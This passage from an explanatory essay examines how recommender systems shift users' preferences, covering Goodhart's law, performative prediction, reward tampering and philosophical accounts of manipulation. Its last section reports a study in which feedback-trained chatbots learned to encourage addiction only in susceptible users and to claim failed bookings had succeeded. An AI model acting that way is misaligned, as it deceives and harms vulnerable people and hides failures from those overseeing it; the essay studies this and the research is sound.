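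For this reason Farquhar and colleagues add the condition that the delicate thing must also be stable, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable thing to a puzzle box that opens easily if you press the right spots, but not if you fumble with it or even use it as a hammer. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, which would fit the small effects in the experiment with slanted YouTube recommendations. They don't know of a way to prove that something is stable.

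They tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' toy news site, where readers always become more interested in whatever they see. They treated readers' interests as delicate but let the recommenders build loyalty freely. They also compared three ways of filling in the preferences that readers would have had:

- simulate the readers under a default recommender, in this case a random one
- assume a simple rule for how interests develop without steering
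- hold interests at their initial values

All three slowed the drift in readers' interests by a similar amount, with hardly any loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. The simulated default did slightly better than the others. None of them stopped the drift, and even a random recommender caused some. Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, moving learners between copies of the site, looked better at first but led to more drift by the end, because it made the recommenders more accurate, and in this simulation an accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often.

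Like Carroll and colleagues' penalty, the method needs a model of the user. Farquhar and colleagues explain that, beyond a single step, no experiment can measure the effect they want to reward. Suppose a B item makes a woman more loyal to the site and more interested in B, and her loyalty also affects her tastes. To measure the effect of loyalty alone, researchers would need to observe her with the loyalty the B item produced and the tastes she would have had without the item. No real person can be in both conditions at once, so the company has to simulate her or make assumptions it can't test.

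Carroll and colleagues' penalty applies to any predicted change, including side effects like the drift on the toy news site. But it also rewards the recommender for holding a user's tastes in place, because she is more likely to choose things that suited her initial preferences if those preferences haven't changed. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that tries to keep people's preferences static, which is partly why they add the natural baseline.

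### Tests with real data

There seems to be no published test of Carroll and colleagues' estimates on real users. The closest work uses real data to make simulated users more realistic. *Understanding or Manipulation* (2022) presents a benchmark that records users' initial preferences, trains various recommenders on data from simulated interactions, and measures how far each leads users to choose things they did not initially favour. The benchmark uses both synthetic and real-world datasets. Recommenders with high click rates were not necessarily better at identifying users' initial preferences, and some got clicks by leading users away from those preferences. Training data made a large difference, especially for the more powerful recommenders, which is a reason to test each recommender with the data it will really use.

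The same paper recommends treating manipulation as a constraint, so that a recommender maximises engagement within a set limit. In the two-topic example, the company could require the items shown to average at least 0.45 expected clicks under the user's initial tastes. The recommender could then show B at most one time in six, however long the feed. Later clicks can outweigh a fixed penalty, but not a limit. Her taste for B could still change, because seven B items in 42 would be enough to raise it to 90%.

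In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked at Meta, look for a compromise between clicks and harm when recommendations can make people more inclined to consume harmful content. Their recommenders produced more clicks and less harm than the alternatives they tried, but the users were again simulated, with real film data only as the starting point.

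Other researchers fit models of changing preferences directly to real logs. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) does this with data that include people's book choices. For a user whose reading changed a lot, the model's summary of her preferences moved most when the mix of categories she chose changed most. This shows that the model follows changes in behaviour, but not what caused them. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* says that a 2023 model of this kind mainly covers shifts from outside causes, rather than shifts that the recommendations produce. A company that wants to predict the effect of its own recommender needs to model the shifts that its recommendations produce.

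The rules of preference change could also come from psychology experiments. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) draws on the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like things more as they see them more often, as happens with topic B. The effect is well established, but many of the experiments used meaningless material, such as Japanese characters shown to people who can't read them, to ensure that nobody had seen it before. Such material is very different from a video feed. Research on advertising is closer, and a company could at least check whether its network predicts effects of a similar size.

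What people say they want could provide another check. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compares the news categories that 698 users had listed in their profiles with the categories they clicked on. For 77% of users, the category they clicked on most was one they had listed, but the number of categories in both sets, divided by the number in either, averaged only 0.23. The profiles are snapshots, so they can't show whether the clicks had moved away from the stated preferences or had never matched them. A service that kept dated copies of each profile could look for such a shift, and could test whether a network trained on clicks also predicts changes in what people say they want.

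A platform could test the whole method by leaving one recommender out. It would train the network on logs from all its other recommenders, then use it to predict how the omitted one would change users' preferences over, say, eight weeks. It would then run that recommender on a randomly chosen group and, at the end, show that group and a control group the same fixed set of videos. If the network predicted the difference between the groups' responses, the platform would have some reason to trust its predictions for a recommender that nobody has used yet.

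## Is preference change a case of Goodhart's law?

Companies train recommenders on engagement, a measurable proxy that they hope follows what people want. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure stops tracking its target when someone optimises it.

A recommender that changes what people want could bring clicks and wants closer together, because people may end up wanting what they click on. This makes it a less obvious example of Goodhart's law than it seems. A useful comparison is the ordinary case, in which clicks differ from wants that stay the same.

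### When clicks misrepresent fixed wants

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a company that wants to make its users happy but can observe only their engagement. The users have inconsistent preferences, so their choices in the moment can differ from what they actually want.

An invented example shows how this can mislead the company. A woman opens a video app to watch one video, which is worth 5 to her. After each video, she watches another on impulse with probability p. Each extra video is worth −0.5 to her, because she would rather be asleep. On average she watches p/(1 − p) extra videos.

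| Probability of watching another | Videos per visit | Value of the visit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 20 | −4.5 |

As the company makes the follow-up videos more tempting, she watches more and gets less out of it. Above a probability of about 0.91, she would be better off not opening the app, and if she notices this she may delete it. Similarly, in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, changes to a platform can steadily raise engagement until users abruptly quit "cold turkey". More engagement can also mean that users are better off in their model, depending on how the content changes. If the company made the first video better, the woman might open the app more often and be happier.

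*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports experiments comparing recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose items that matched their actual preferences, and they enjoyed them more. But when recommendations matched their ideal preferences, they felt better off and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. So even enjoyment, which seems closer to the target than clicks, was an imperfect guide to whether people thought the service was good for them.

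### What X's ranking amplified

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, looked for this gap on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked the user whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

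Overall, users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological political tweets. The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about that side. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the service with the ranked feed, so the extra time did not mean that they wanted the political tweets it showed them.

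Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. So if the goal includes users hearing from people they disagree with, stated preference is a faulty proxy too. A platform could perhaps do better, because it can choose from far more than twenty tweets. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

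Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared feeds with people's general values instead of their opinions of particular posts. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users of X, who rated the importance of 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values that posts expressed. The researchers then checked how well each user's ranking of the values matched two other rankings:

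- how often each value appeared in posts from the accounts the user followed
- how strongly the algorithm favoured posts expressing each value when it picked from those accounts for the For You feed

They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. On average, users' values had a correlation of 0.302 with the posts from accounts they followed (95% confidence interval 0.284 to 0.320) and −0.150 with what the algorithm amplified (−0.169 to −0.132). People had chosen accounts that roughly shared their values, and the algorithm then tended to amplify the posts that fitted those values least. The correlation with amplified posts was more negative for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041). In a replication, it was −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans.

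Epstein and colleagues think replies explain much of this. The posts that participants liked or reposted matched their values fairly well (correlations between 0.22 and 0.41), but the posts they replied to did not (−0.070 for Democrats and 0.056 for Republicans). Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but in X's 2023 documentation a predicted reply counts up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. If people reply to posts that offend them, the algorithm will show them more such posts, which will get more replies.

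This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The data on participants' own engagement contain 961 events from 149 people, so if the 6.8% applies to these events, there were only about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs an experimental test. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a summary from the university where much of the team worked, goes further than the paper in reporting that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. That doesn't fit the figures for likes and reposts.

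According to 404 Media's *X’s Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), X did not respond to a request for comment. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, confirmed that the algorithm had once favoured replies but wrote that "this is no longer true". He said the company knew angry replies were causing people to see more angry material, and the boost for replies to friends' posts had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The quoted post gives no data to support this. X's August weights still count a predicted reply ten times as much as a predicted like, down from 27 times in 2023.

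*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to rank feeds by values instead. The team built a browser extension to do this, and Epstein told Stanford HAI that it could lead to feeds that merely echo people's tastes. Milli and colleagues saw something similar when they ranked tweets by stated preference.

All of these results could hold even if no one's preferences had changed. A man can spend years replying furiously to posts he hates without ever coming to like them.

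### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. The goal is whatever the person doing the optimising intends. They describe four variants:

- **Regressional.** Every measure contains some error, so the items with the highest scores tend to have errors in their favour. If quality and error vary by the same amount, a post that scores two points above average is on average only one point better.
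- **Extremal.** The measure tracks the goal under ordinary conditions but not at extreme values. Someone who watches videos for twenty minutes probably enjoys them, while someone who watches for six hours may just be unable to sleep.
- **Causal.** Acting on the measure changes its relationship with the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a planner who uses wind speeds to place windmills, but builds so many that they slow the wind.
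- **Adversarial.** Other people with their own goals exploit the measure. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect the reward.

Each of these can happen in a feed even if users' preferences never change. Accidental taps are a regressional problem, and writers who provoke strangers to get replies are an adversarial one. If a company turns on autoplay to raise viewing time, viewing time becomes a worse guide to what people choose, which is a causal problem.

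El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which optimising the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur, and that Goodhart's law is more likely to hold when the gaps are long-tailed. A feed could easily have gaps like this. Most posts might get roughly the engagement they deserve while a few get enormous numbers of angry replies, and a system that ranks by engagement would rank those few highest.

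### Does a changed taste fit any of them?

In the two-topic example, a recommender that shows only B raises the user's click rate on B from 20% to 90%. The table shows the value of ten A items and ten B items, measured in expected clicks, under her preferences at different times.

| Standard | Ten A items | Ten B items |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks the company counts | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| Her wants when she sees each item | 5.0 | 6.2 |
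| Her wants at the start | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Her wants after ten items | 5.0 | 9.0 |

Her clicks match what she wants at every step, so they are a perfect proxy if the company's goal is to give her what she wants at the time. By the end, she would value those ten B items even more than her clicks indicated. The outcome is worse only by her earlier preferences, which favored A.

The regressional variant doesn't apply, since the example contains no error. The causal variant is a better candidate than the extremal one because the recommender changed the user. Manheim and Garrabrant use the extremal variant for cases where someone selects among existing possibilities without intervening in the system. The example resembles that variant if the goal is to satisfy her original tastes, because clicks stop being a good guide to those tastes once she has seen a lot of B.

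They divide the causal variant into three cases, and which of them applies depends on the goal:

- In metric manipulation, someone changes the measure directly, like a teacher who alters grades. This doesn't fit, because the user really does click more, and for the usual reason.
- In an intermediary intervention, someone changes a link in the chain between the goal and the measure. If the goal is to satisfy the user's original tastes, the chain runs from those tastes to her current tastes to her clicks. The recommender changes her current tastes, so her clicks no longer give information about her original ones. This fits well.
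- In a shared cause intervention, someone changes a thing that affects both the goal and the measure. If the goal is to satisfy her current wants, her taste for B affects both her satisfaction and her clicks. Strengthening it raises both. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that such an intervention need not make the outcome worse, though it can make further optimisation less useful.

Preference change can also be compared to the cobra story. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of that story, an authority rewards someone according to a measure, and that person finds a cause of the measure that the authority had overlooked or treated as constant. The cobra breeders did this by increasing the number of cobras. Similarly, a company that rewards a recommender for clicks may assume that users' tastes are constant, and a long-horizon recommender may learn to change them. The comparison is weaker for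 a myopic recommender, which changes tastes only as a side effect. It also assumes that the company wanted to serve the tastes people already had, just as the British wanted fewer cobras.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Goodhart's law describes what happens to a measure. Research on performative prediction describes the same loop but focuses on the model, whose predictions affect the people it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced this framework in *Performative Prediction* (2020) and mention recommendations that shape preferences as one example. Another is a bank that predicts a borrower will default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

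They write θ for a model's settings (here it has nothing to do with a user's tastes), D(θ) for the population that results from using the model, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss, or error, on a person z from that population. The performative risk is the average loss on the population that the model itself produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the population that this model produces. Retraining a stable model on fresh data would return the same model. But a different model might still have a lower loss on the population that it would itself produce.

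Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and the same calculation works for baking videos. Suppose half of an app's users are bakers. If predictions had no effect, bakers would click on 70% of the baking videos they see, and the other users would click on 30%. A model predicts a click rate of 50% + s for bakers and 50% − s for the others. The app shows a video more prominently when its predicted click rate is higher, so the actual click rates become 70% + s/4 for bakers and 30% − s/4 for the others.

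| Model | Prediction for bakers | Bakers' actual click rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Stable | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

If a company starts with the model that ignores its influence and keeps retraining, the prediction for bakers goes from 70% to 75%, 76.3% and 76.6%, and settles at 76.7%. The model's predictions then match the behaviour it has helped to shape. The optimal model has a lower prediction error, even though it overstates bakers' click rate by ten percentage points. The overstatement pushes their actual rate up to 80% and the other group's down to 20%. People whose behaviour is further from 50–50 are easier to predict, and this reduces the error by more than the overstatement adds.

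In the general version of the example, μ is the groups' original distance from 50% (here 0.2) and ε is the strength of the model's influence (here 0.25). The stable value of s is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε), so the optimal model always goes further from 50% when the influence is positive. It reaches a lower error partly by steering the population. Performative risk doesn't count this steering as a fault, because it measures only the loss of whoever uses the model. Ordinary retraining also moved the bakers, from 70% to 76.7%, but it stopped moving them once its predictions came true.

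Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if three conditions hold:

- The loss is strongly convex in the model's settings. Roughly, it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. The number γ measures how steeply the bowl curves.
- The loss is smooth, so that a small change in the data or the settings changes its slope only a little. The number β limits how much.
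- The population isn't too sensitive to the model. Changing the settings by some amount may shift the population by at most ε times that amount, and ε must be less than γ/β.

(γ and β have different meanings here than in earlier formulas.) Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is one quarter, five rounds remove more than 99.9% of the distance.

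If any condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 when the model predicts 0.5 or more and 1 when it predicts less, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. A real audience could behave a little like this if people tired of whatever the feed showed them most and missed it when it disappeared.

When influence is weak, there is less to gain from steering. Under somewhat different conditions, Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L measures how strongly the loss depends on the data. However, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that stable models can be far from optimal, and develop methods for lowering the performative risk directly. These methods make sense for a company that wants an accurate model of traffic or loan defaults.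 A company that applied them to its users' tastes would also be searching for the population that best suits its model. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) compares the optimum with a Stackelberg game, where one player moves first, anticipating how the others will respond.

The framework fits changing tastes imperfectly because it assumes that using the same model at two different times produces the same population. In the two-topic example, a user who prefers A on her first day may prefer B if another recommender has already shown her ten B items, so the effect of a recommender that shows A depends on what she saw before. Follows made under X's algorithmic feed persisted after it was switched off, which suggests that past recommendations have lasting effects on real populations too.

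If the framework is applied only to users' final preferences, the two-topic example has two stable recommenders. One shows only A to a user who continues to prefer A, and the other shows only B to a user who ends up preferring B. Both predict their users' preferences correctly, so retraining changes neither of them, and the company can't use accuracy to choose between them. It could choose by clicks, which are higher for the recommender that shows only B.

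### Changing the user or changing the reward

If a recommender gets more reward by changing the user, has it tampered with its reward? This matters for the Goodhart question because reward tampering is an extreme case of a measure no longer tracking its goal. A recommender would be tampering, for instance, if it edited its own code so that each click counted double.

Everitt and colleagues had suggested that the social manipulation of users might be a form of reward tampering. The idea is natural because the user's reaction determines whether a recommendation earns a reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans disagree. They argue that a recommender's reward function is an explicit formula, such as one point for each click, and that this formula stays the same. The user is part of the recommender's environment. Her opinions affect which clicks follow which recommendations, and a Markov decision process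 represents this in its transition rule. They therefore call user tampering "transition tampering".

Work on reward tampering typically assumes that the reward function has a correct setting that the system's actions can't change, but recommendations can change a user's opinions. Kasirzadeh and Evans examine several proposed remedies for reward tampering and find that most require the hidden quantity, here the user's opinions, to have no effect on what the system observes next. A recommender can't meet this requirement because it learns about people only through their clicks, which depend on their opinions.

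In principle, a company could remove the recommender's incentive to change a user's preferences. It would build an explicit model of her current preferences and reward each recommendation by how much engagement the model predicts, whatever she actually does. But if her tastes changed for reasons of her own, the model would be out of date, so the company would still need something like Carroll and colleagues' natural baseline.

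Kasirzadeh and Evans are right about the formula, but a company's purpose isn't the same as its formula. Suppose the company's purpose is to show people things they value, and it treats clicks as evidence of that. The user then both produces the clicks and judges whether the company has succeeded. A recommender that changes her tastes leaves the formula alone but changes the person who judges success. That makes Everitt and colleagues' suggestion easier to understand, even if the remedies don't carry over.

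### Three answers

**It is causal Goodhart.** On this view, the company's goal is to serve the tastes that people bring to the service, and its own recommendations break the link between those tastes and clicks. The view has the advantage of needing no new theory. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that a causal Goodhart effect doesn't require a mistake about how the system works, so a company could understand its users perfectly and still cause one. The view also implies a remedy, which is to estimate how recommendations affect tastes before relying on clicks. Its weakness is the assumption that people arrive with tastes of their own. Someone who has used recommended feeds since age thirteen has no adult tastes from before, and any estimate of what those tastes would have been is a guess that nobody can check.

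**Preference change is a fifth kind of Goodhart's law.** Manheim and Garrabrant describe four variants, in which the goal is a fixed function that scores each state of the world and the measure diverges from it. When a recommender changes what someone wants, the goal moves towards the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant say there are "at least four" mechanisms, which leaves room for another. *Embedded Agency* (2019) repeats the phrase, but neither work proposes this fifth kind.

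The best argument for treating preference change as a separate category is that the usual check fails. A company that suspects its measure has gone wrong can ask people whether they like what they are getting, which is how Milli and colleagues found the problem with political tweets. But suppose X changes nothing and its users gradually adopt the values its algorithm amplifies, such as tradition and conformity to rules. If Epstein and colleagues repeated their study in ten years, the correlation might have risen from −0.150 to 0.1. The feed would seem to have improved, although only the users had changed. Regressional errors, by contrast, are fairly easy to deal with, and *Embedded Agency* suggests allowing for them when estimating how good a high-scoring option really is.

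A critic could reply that a person's tastes are part of the state of the world, so a fixed function can score states in which she has different tastes, and preference change becomes an ordinary causal case of Goodhart's law. That works mathematically, but somebody has to judge how good it is for a gardener to become a baker compared with remaining a gardener, and no measure of her current satisfaction can determine that.

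Preference change may not be a proxy failure, because the company may only have meant to give people what they want at the time. If those wants depend partly on what people have seen, there was never a fixed target from which clicks could diverge. Kasirzadeh and Evans's description supports this view, since the recommender earns its reward exactly as its designers specified. Perdomo and colleagues' stable models support it too, because their predictions are accurate for the population that results from using them.

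This answer seems too generous, because it would count as a success any recommender that leaves its users content, even one that has led them to want whatever is cheapest to supply. Defenders of the answer can reply that such a recommender is bad because the company has the wrong goal, which better measurement would not fix. That reply is reasonable, and it implies that a recommender can be bad without any proxy failure.

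All three answers include the same description of what happens to the user in the two-topic example, but they differ over what the company was trying to do. Companies rarely state their aims precisely enough to settle the question. For example, "showing people what they want" could refer to what they want today or what they wanted last year.

The causal answer is most convincing when a user has recorded what they want. Suppose a woman uses Facebook's new tools to ask for more gardening and fewer arguments. If six months later she has deleted the request and clicks mostly on arguments, the company still has her original request as a dated target to compare with her clicks. It would also need a comparison group to learn whether the recommender had changed her mind.

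## Is it manipulation if nobody intends it?

Critics often say that a feed manipulates people when it changes what they want. Manipulation normally implies intent, but in several of the cases described so far, nobody at the company planned the change. Whether these cases still count as manipulation depends on what makes an influence manipulative, which philosophers disagree about.

### What philosophers mean by manipulation

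*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, last revised March 2026) gives the example of Irving, who has tried to change Tonya's mind by giving her reasons and failed. Without using force, he could still make her feel guilty, nag her, exaggerate the advantages of his option, or make her doubt her own judgement. People commonly call all of these manipulation, and philosophers have tried to work out what they share.

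On one account, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. If a message flashed too briefly to notice could make cinema audiences buy a drink, it would work without their thinking about it. But most everyday manipulation leaves people able to think, so a strict version of this account excludes it. A looser version counts any influence that doesn't work through reasons, which would make it manipulative to dress up for a job interview. Some philosophers therefore ask whether the influence makes a person's thinking worse. In Massimo Renzo's version, the manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to the reasons they have.

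*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. It counts an influence as covert if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. The main difficulty for this account is that some manipulation is visible. When a teenager nags for a new phone, for example, the parent knows what the teenager is trying to achieve.

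Other accounts explain manipulation as trickery or as pressure. A trickster gets someone to adopt a faulty belief, emotion or desire, as Iago does when he makes Othello wrongly suspicious. Pressure, such as nagging or emotional blackmail, makes refusing unpleasant but still leaves the person a real choice. Neither account covers every case, so some philosophers count either trickery or pressure as manipulation, which leaves open what two such different things have in common.

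Suppose a feed shows a gardener baking videos until she loves baking. She needn't have acquired any false belief, a love of baking isn't faulty, and nothing unpleasant happens to her if she scrolls past. The definition of manipulation as hidden influence fits best, because she probably doesn't know that the feed changed her taste. But most of these definitions also require an intention. Robert Noggle's account, for example, defines manipulation by what the influencer is trying to do to the other person's attitudes. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner 2024) calls it the most significant of recent efforts.

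### Four tests for AI systems

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, looked for a notion of manipulation that could apply when a system's designers don't intend any. (Micah Carroll also led the work on penalising preference shifts.) They drew four tests from the earlier literature:

- Incentive: would influencing people in this way increase the system's reward in training?
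- Intent: does the system behave as if it were planning how the influence will serve some objective?
- Covertness: how unaware are people of the way the system is trying to change them?
- Harm: would the person have been better off overall without the system's action?

Having an incentive to manipulate and behaving manipulatively are treated as separate tests because each has problems. An untrained system could, by an extraordinary fluke, behave manipulatively without any incentive, and a trained one may never act on the incentive it has.

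The table applies the tests to three ways of giving someone a new taste. The first two are the greedy loop and the long-horizon planner from the two-topic example, and the third is a teacher who tells her class she hopes they will come to love poetry.

| Test | Greedy feedback loop | Long-horizon planner | Open teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Not from next-click training, though the company's choice between versions can add one | Yes | Yes, if she cares about the result |
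| Intent | No | Yes, if training found the strategy | Yes |
| Covertness | High for most users | High for most users | Low |
| Harm | Depends on the taste and the baseline | Depends on the taste and the baseline | Usually none |

The teacher has more intent than the greedy loop, yet few people would call her manipulative. Carroll and colleagues would explain this by her openness. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and agrees to it, and coercion if the person knows but doesn't agree. People can even ask a recommender to influence them, for example to get them interested in mathematics. But guilt trips don't clearly fit this scheme, because people notice them and don't agree to them, but could still resist. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) therefore treats covertness as a good but sometimes misleading sign of manipulation.

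Philosophers' accounts of manipulation differ most on the greedy loop. Its influence is hidden, but nobody is targeting a weakness, so it probably falls outside Susser and colleagues' definition. Marcia Baron's account could include it. She argues that a manipulator can be unaware of any intention to manipulate, as long as they pursue some aim and are reckless about how. The software isn't reckless, but if the company's managers want clicks, know that the loop changes people's tastes, and don't care, then on Baron's view the company could be manipulating people, even though its recommender does no planning.

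The accounts divide differently over the planner. Claudia Mills describes a manipulator as someone who knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. A recommender can't do this, because it has no opinion about reasons. Other philosophers judge whether the belief or reason the target ends up with is actually faulty, whatever the influencer thinks of it, and that test could apply to software. The disagreement reflects different interests. Intent matters for deciding whether to blame Irving, but a user worried about her own tastes mostly needs to know what happened to them, so the rows on covertness and harm matter more to her than the row on intent.

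### Don't all media shape taste?

Editors, disc jockeys, parents and advertisers all change what people like, often deliberately. In 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire" and compared it to demons that give a person a passion for silk shirts one day and orange squash the next. The philosopher Robert Arrington replied that advertising very rarely manipulates its audience, and Michael Phillips collected extensive evidence that critics vastly overestimate its power. A recommender can't avoid influencing people, because something has to appear at the top of the feed.

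The encyclopedia entry answers the point about unavoidable influence with an example. Passengers in a crowded subway car can't help bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door. Likewise, some accidental influence is inevitable, but this doesn't justify using influence on purpose.

That answers the objection for the planner, but hardly for the greedy loop, whose effects are more like the accidental bumps. Critics usually distinguish the loop from ordinary media by its scale, individual targeting and opacity.

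Scale seems the weakest of these. Television also reached hundreds of millions of people, and reaching more people doesn't make an influence manipulative. Scale does increase the total effect of a small push, and one company's ranking rule affects all its users, whereas the tastes of a thousand editors partly cancel out.

Individual targeting makes a bigger difference. Everyone who buys a newspaper gets the same pages, so rivals can quote them and readers can discuss them. A feed can respond to one person's weaknesses, which is central to Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation. Their companion article *Online Manipulation* (2019) cites journalists who found that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers when they felt "worthless" and "insecure". Targeting also makes misconduct harder to prove. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Willis, who notes that courts usually ask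 how a reasonable person would react to an advertisement, which makes little sense for one aimed at a particular person at a particular time of day. The company may also have produced so many versions that it can't say what any one person saw.

Opacity matters because people can't resist or consent to an influence they don't know about. X has published much of its ranking code, so an expert can often explain why a post ranked highly. But the code doesn't show how last year's feed changed a user's taste, and X may not know either. Although nobody is concealing this influence, it still fits Susser and colleagues' idea of a hidden influence because the user couldn't easily discover it.

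### What intent could mean for a trained recommender

Carroll and colleagues say that a system's having intent, in their sense, doesn't imply that it has a mind or relieve its designers of responsibility. They review several proposals for distinguishing accidental influence from influence that a system reliably produces because it helps the system meet its objective.

Henry Ashton adapted a definition of intent from criminal law. A system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The planner had alternatives and benefits from the user's new taste for B. It is harder to say whether it foresees the change. A recommender trained by Q-learning may have learned that showing B early increases its reward without containing anything an engineer could identify as a prediction about the user's taste.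 A similar definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner requires the action to be at least as good as any alternative according to the system's own model of the world, and that model may also be impossible to find.

The counterfactual reading avoids this problem because it depends only on behaviour. Zachary Kenton and colleagues define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. The corresponding test for a recommender is whether it would make the same choice if that choice had no effect on what the user wants.

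The planner in the two-topic example would not, because the same training would lead it to show A if B items didn't change the user's taste.

After four B items shown by chance, the user clicks on B more often than on A, so the greedy recommender switches to B. It would keep showing B even if further B items had no effect on her, because it responds only to her current taste.

The comparison has to start from the user's present taste. If researchers instead imagined that her taste had never moved from 20%, the greedy recommender would show A, and they would wrongly conclude that it had been steering her. (The definition of exploiting user tampering by Kasirzadeh and Evans compares whole worlds in this way, which is one reason it is so broad.)

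By the counterfactual test, a process can have intent even when the software has none. The buggy version that shows every new user four B items would show them whether or not they changed anyone's tastes, so it has no intent under the test. But the company releases it because it gets more clicks than the other version. If tastes couldn't change, it would get only 3.8 clicks to the other version's 5.0, and the company would reject it. The company's testing procedure therefore favours versions that change users' tastes. Carroll and colleagues warn that repeated retraining and tuning could favour manipulative strategies in this way even when each model optimises only short-term engagement.

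Intent in this sense isn't enough for manipulation. Software that chooses the order of a student's mathematics exercises is supposed to change what she knows, and it would choose differently if the exercises had no effect on her. She is aware of this purpose and wants the software to achieve it.

### Chatbots that learned whom to manipulate

The closest evidence from trained neural networks concerns language-model chatbots rather than feeds. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) asked what happens when a company trains a chatbot on its own users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

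The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model from Meta. It talked with simulated users in four settings: therapy-like conversations, booking tickets or tables, advice about a risky action, and political questions. One language model wrote about 128,000 openings for these conversations, and another played the user and rated each of the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated the cycle with the updated chatbot.

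When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the chatbot learned it within a few cycles. It encouraged users with addictions to continue. When a booking failed, it told the user that the booking had succeeded, or suggested that the trip was a bad idea anyway. The same happened with Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging their addiction, so the researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. Each user had a short background, which for the susceptible ones included traits such as trusting the chatbot too much. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the others appropriate advice.

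Some invented ratings show why training would favour encouraging only susceptible users. Suppose these users make up 2% of the total and rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 5, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and sound advice 7. Giving everyone sound advice earns an average rating of 6.96, and encouraging everyone earns 2.14. Encouraging only the susceptible users earns 7.04, the highest possible average. A company that saw its average rise from 6.96 to 7.04 would have little reason to suspect a problem.

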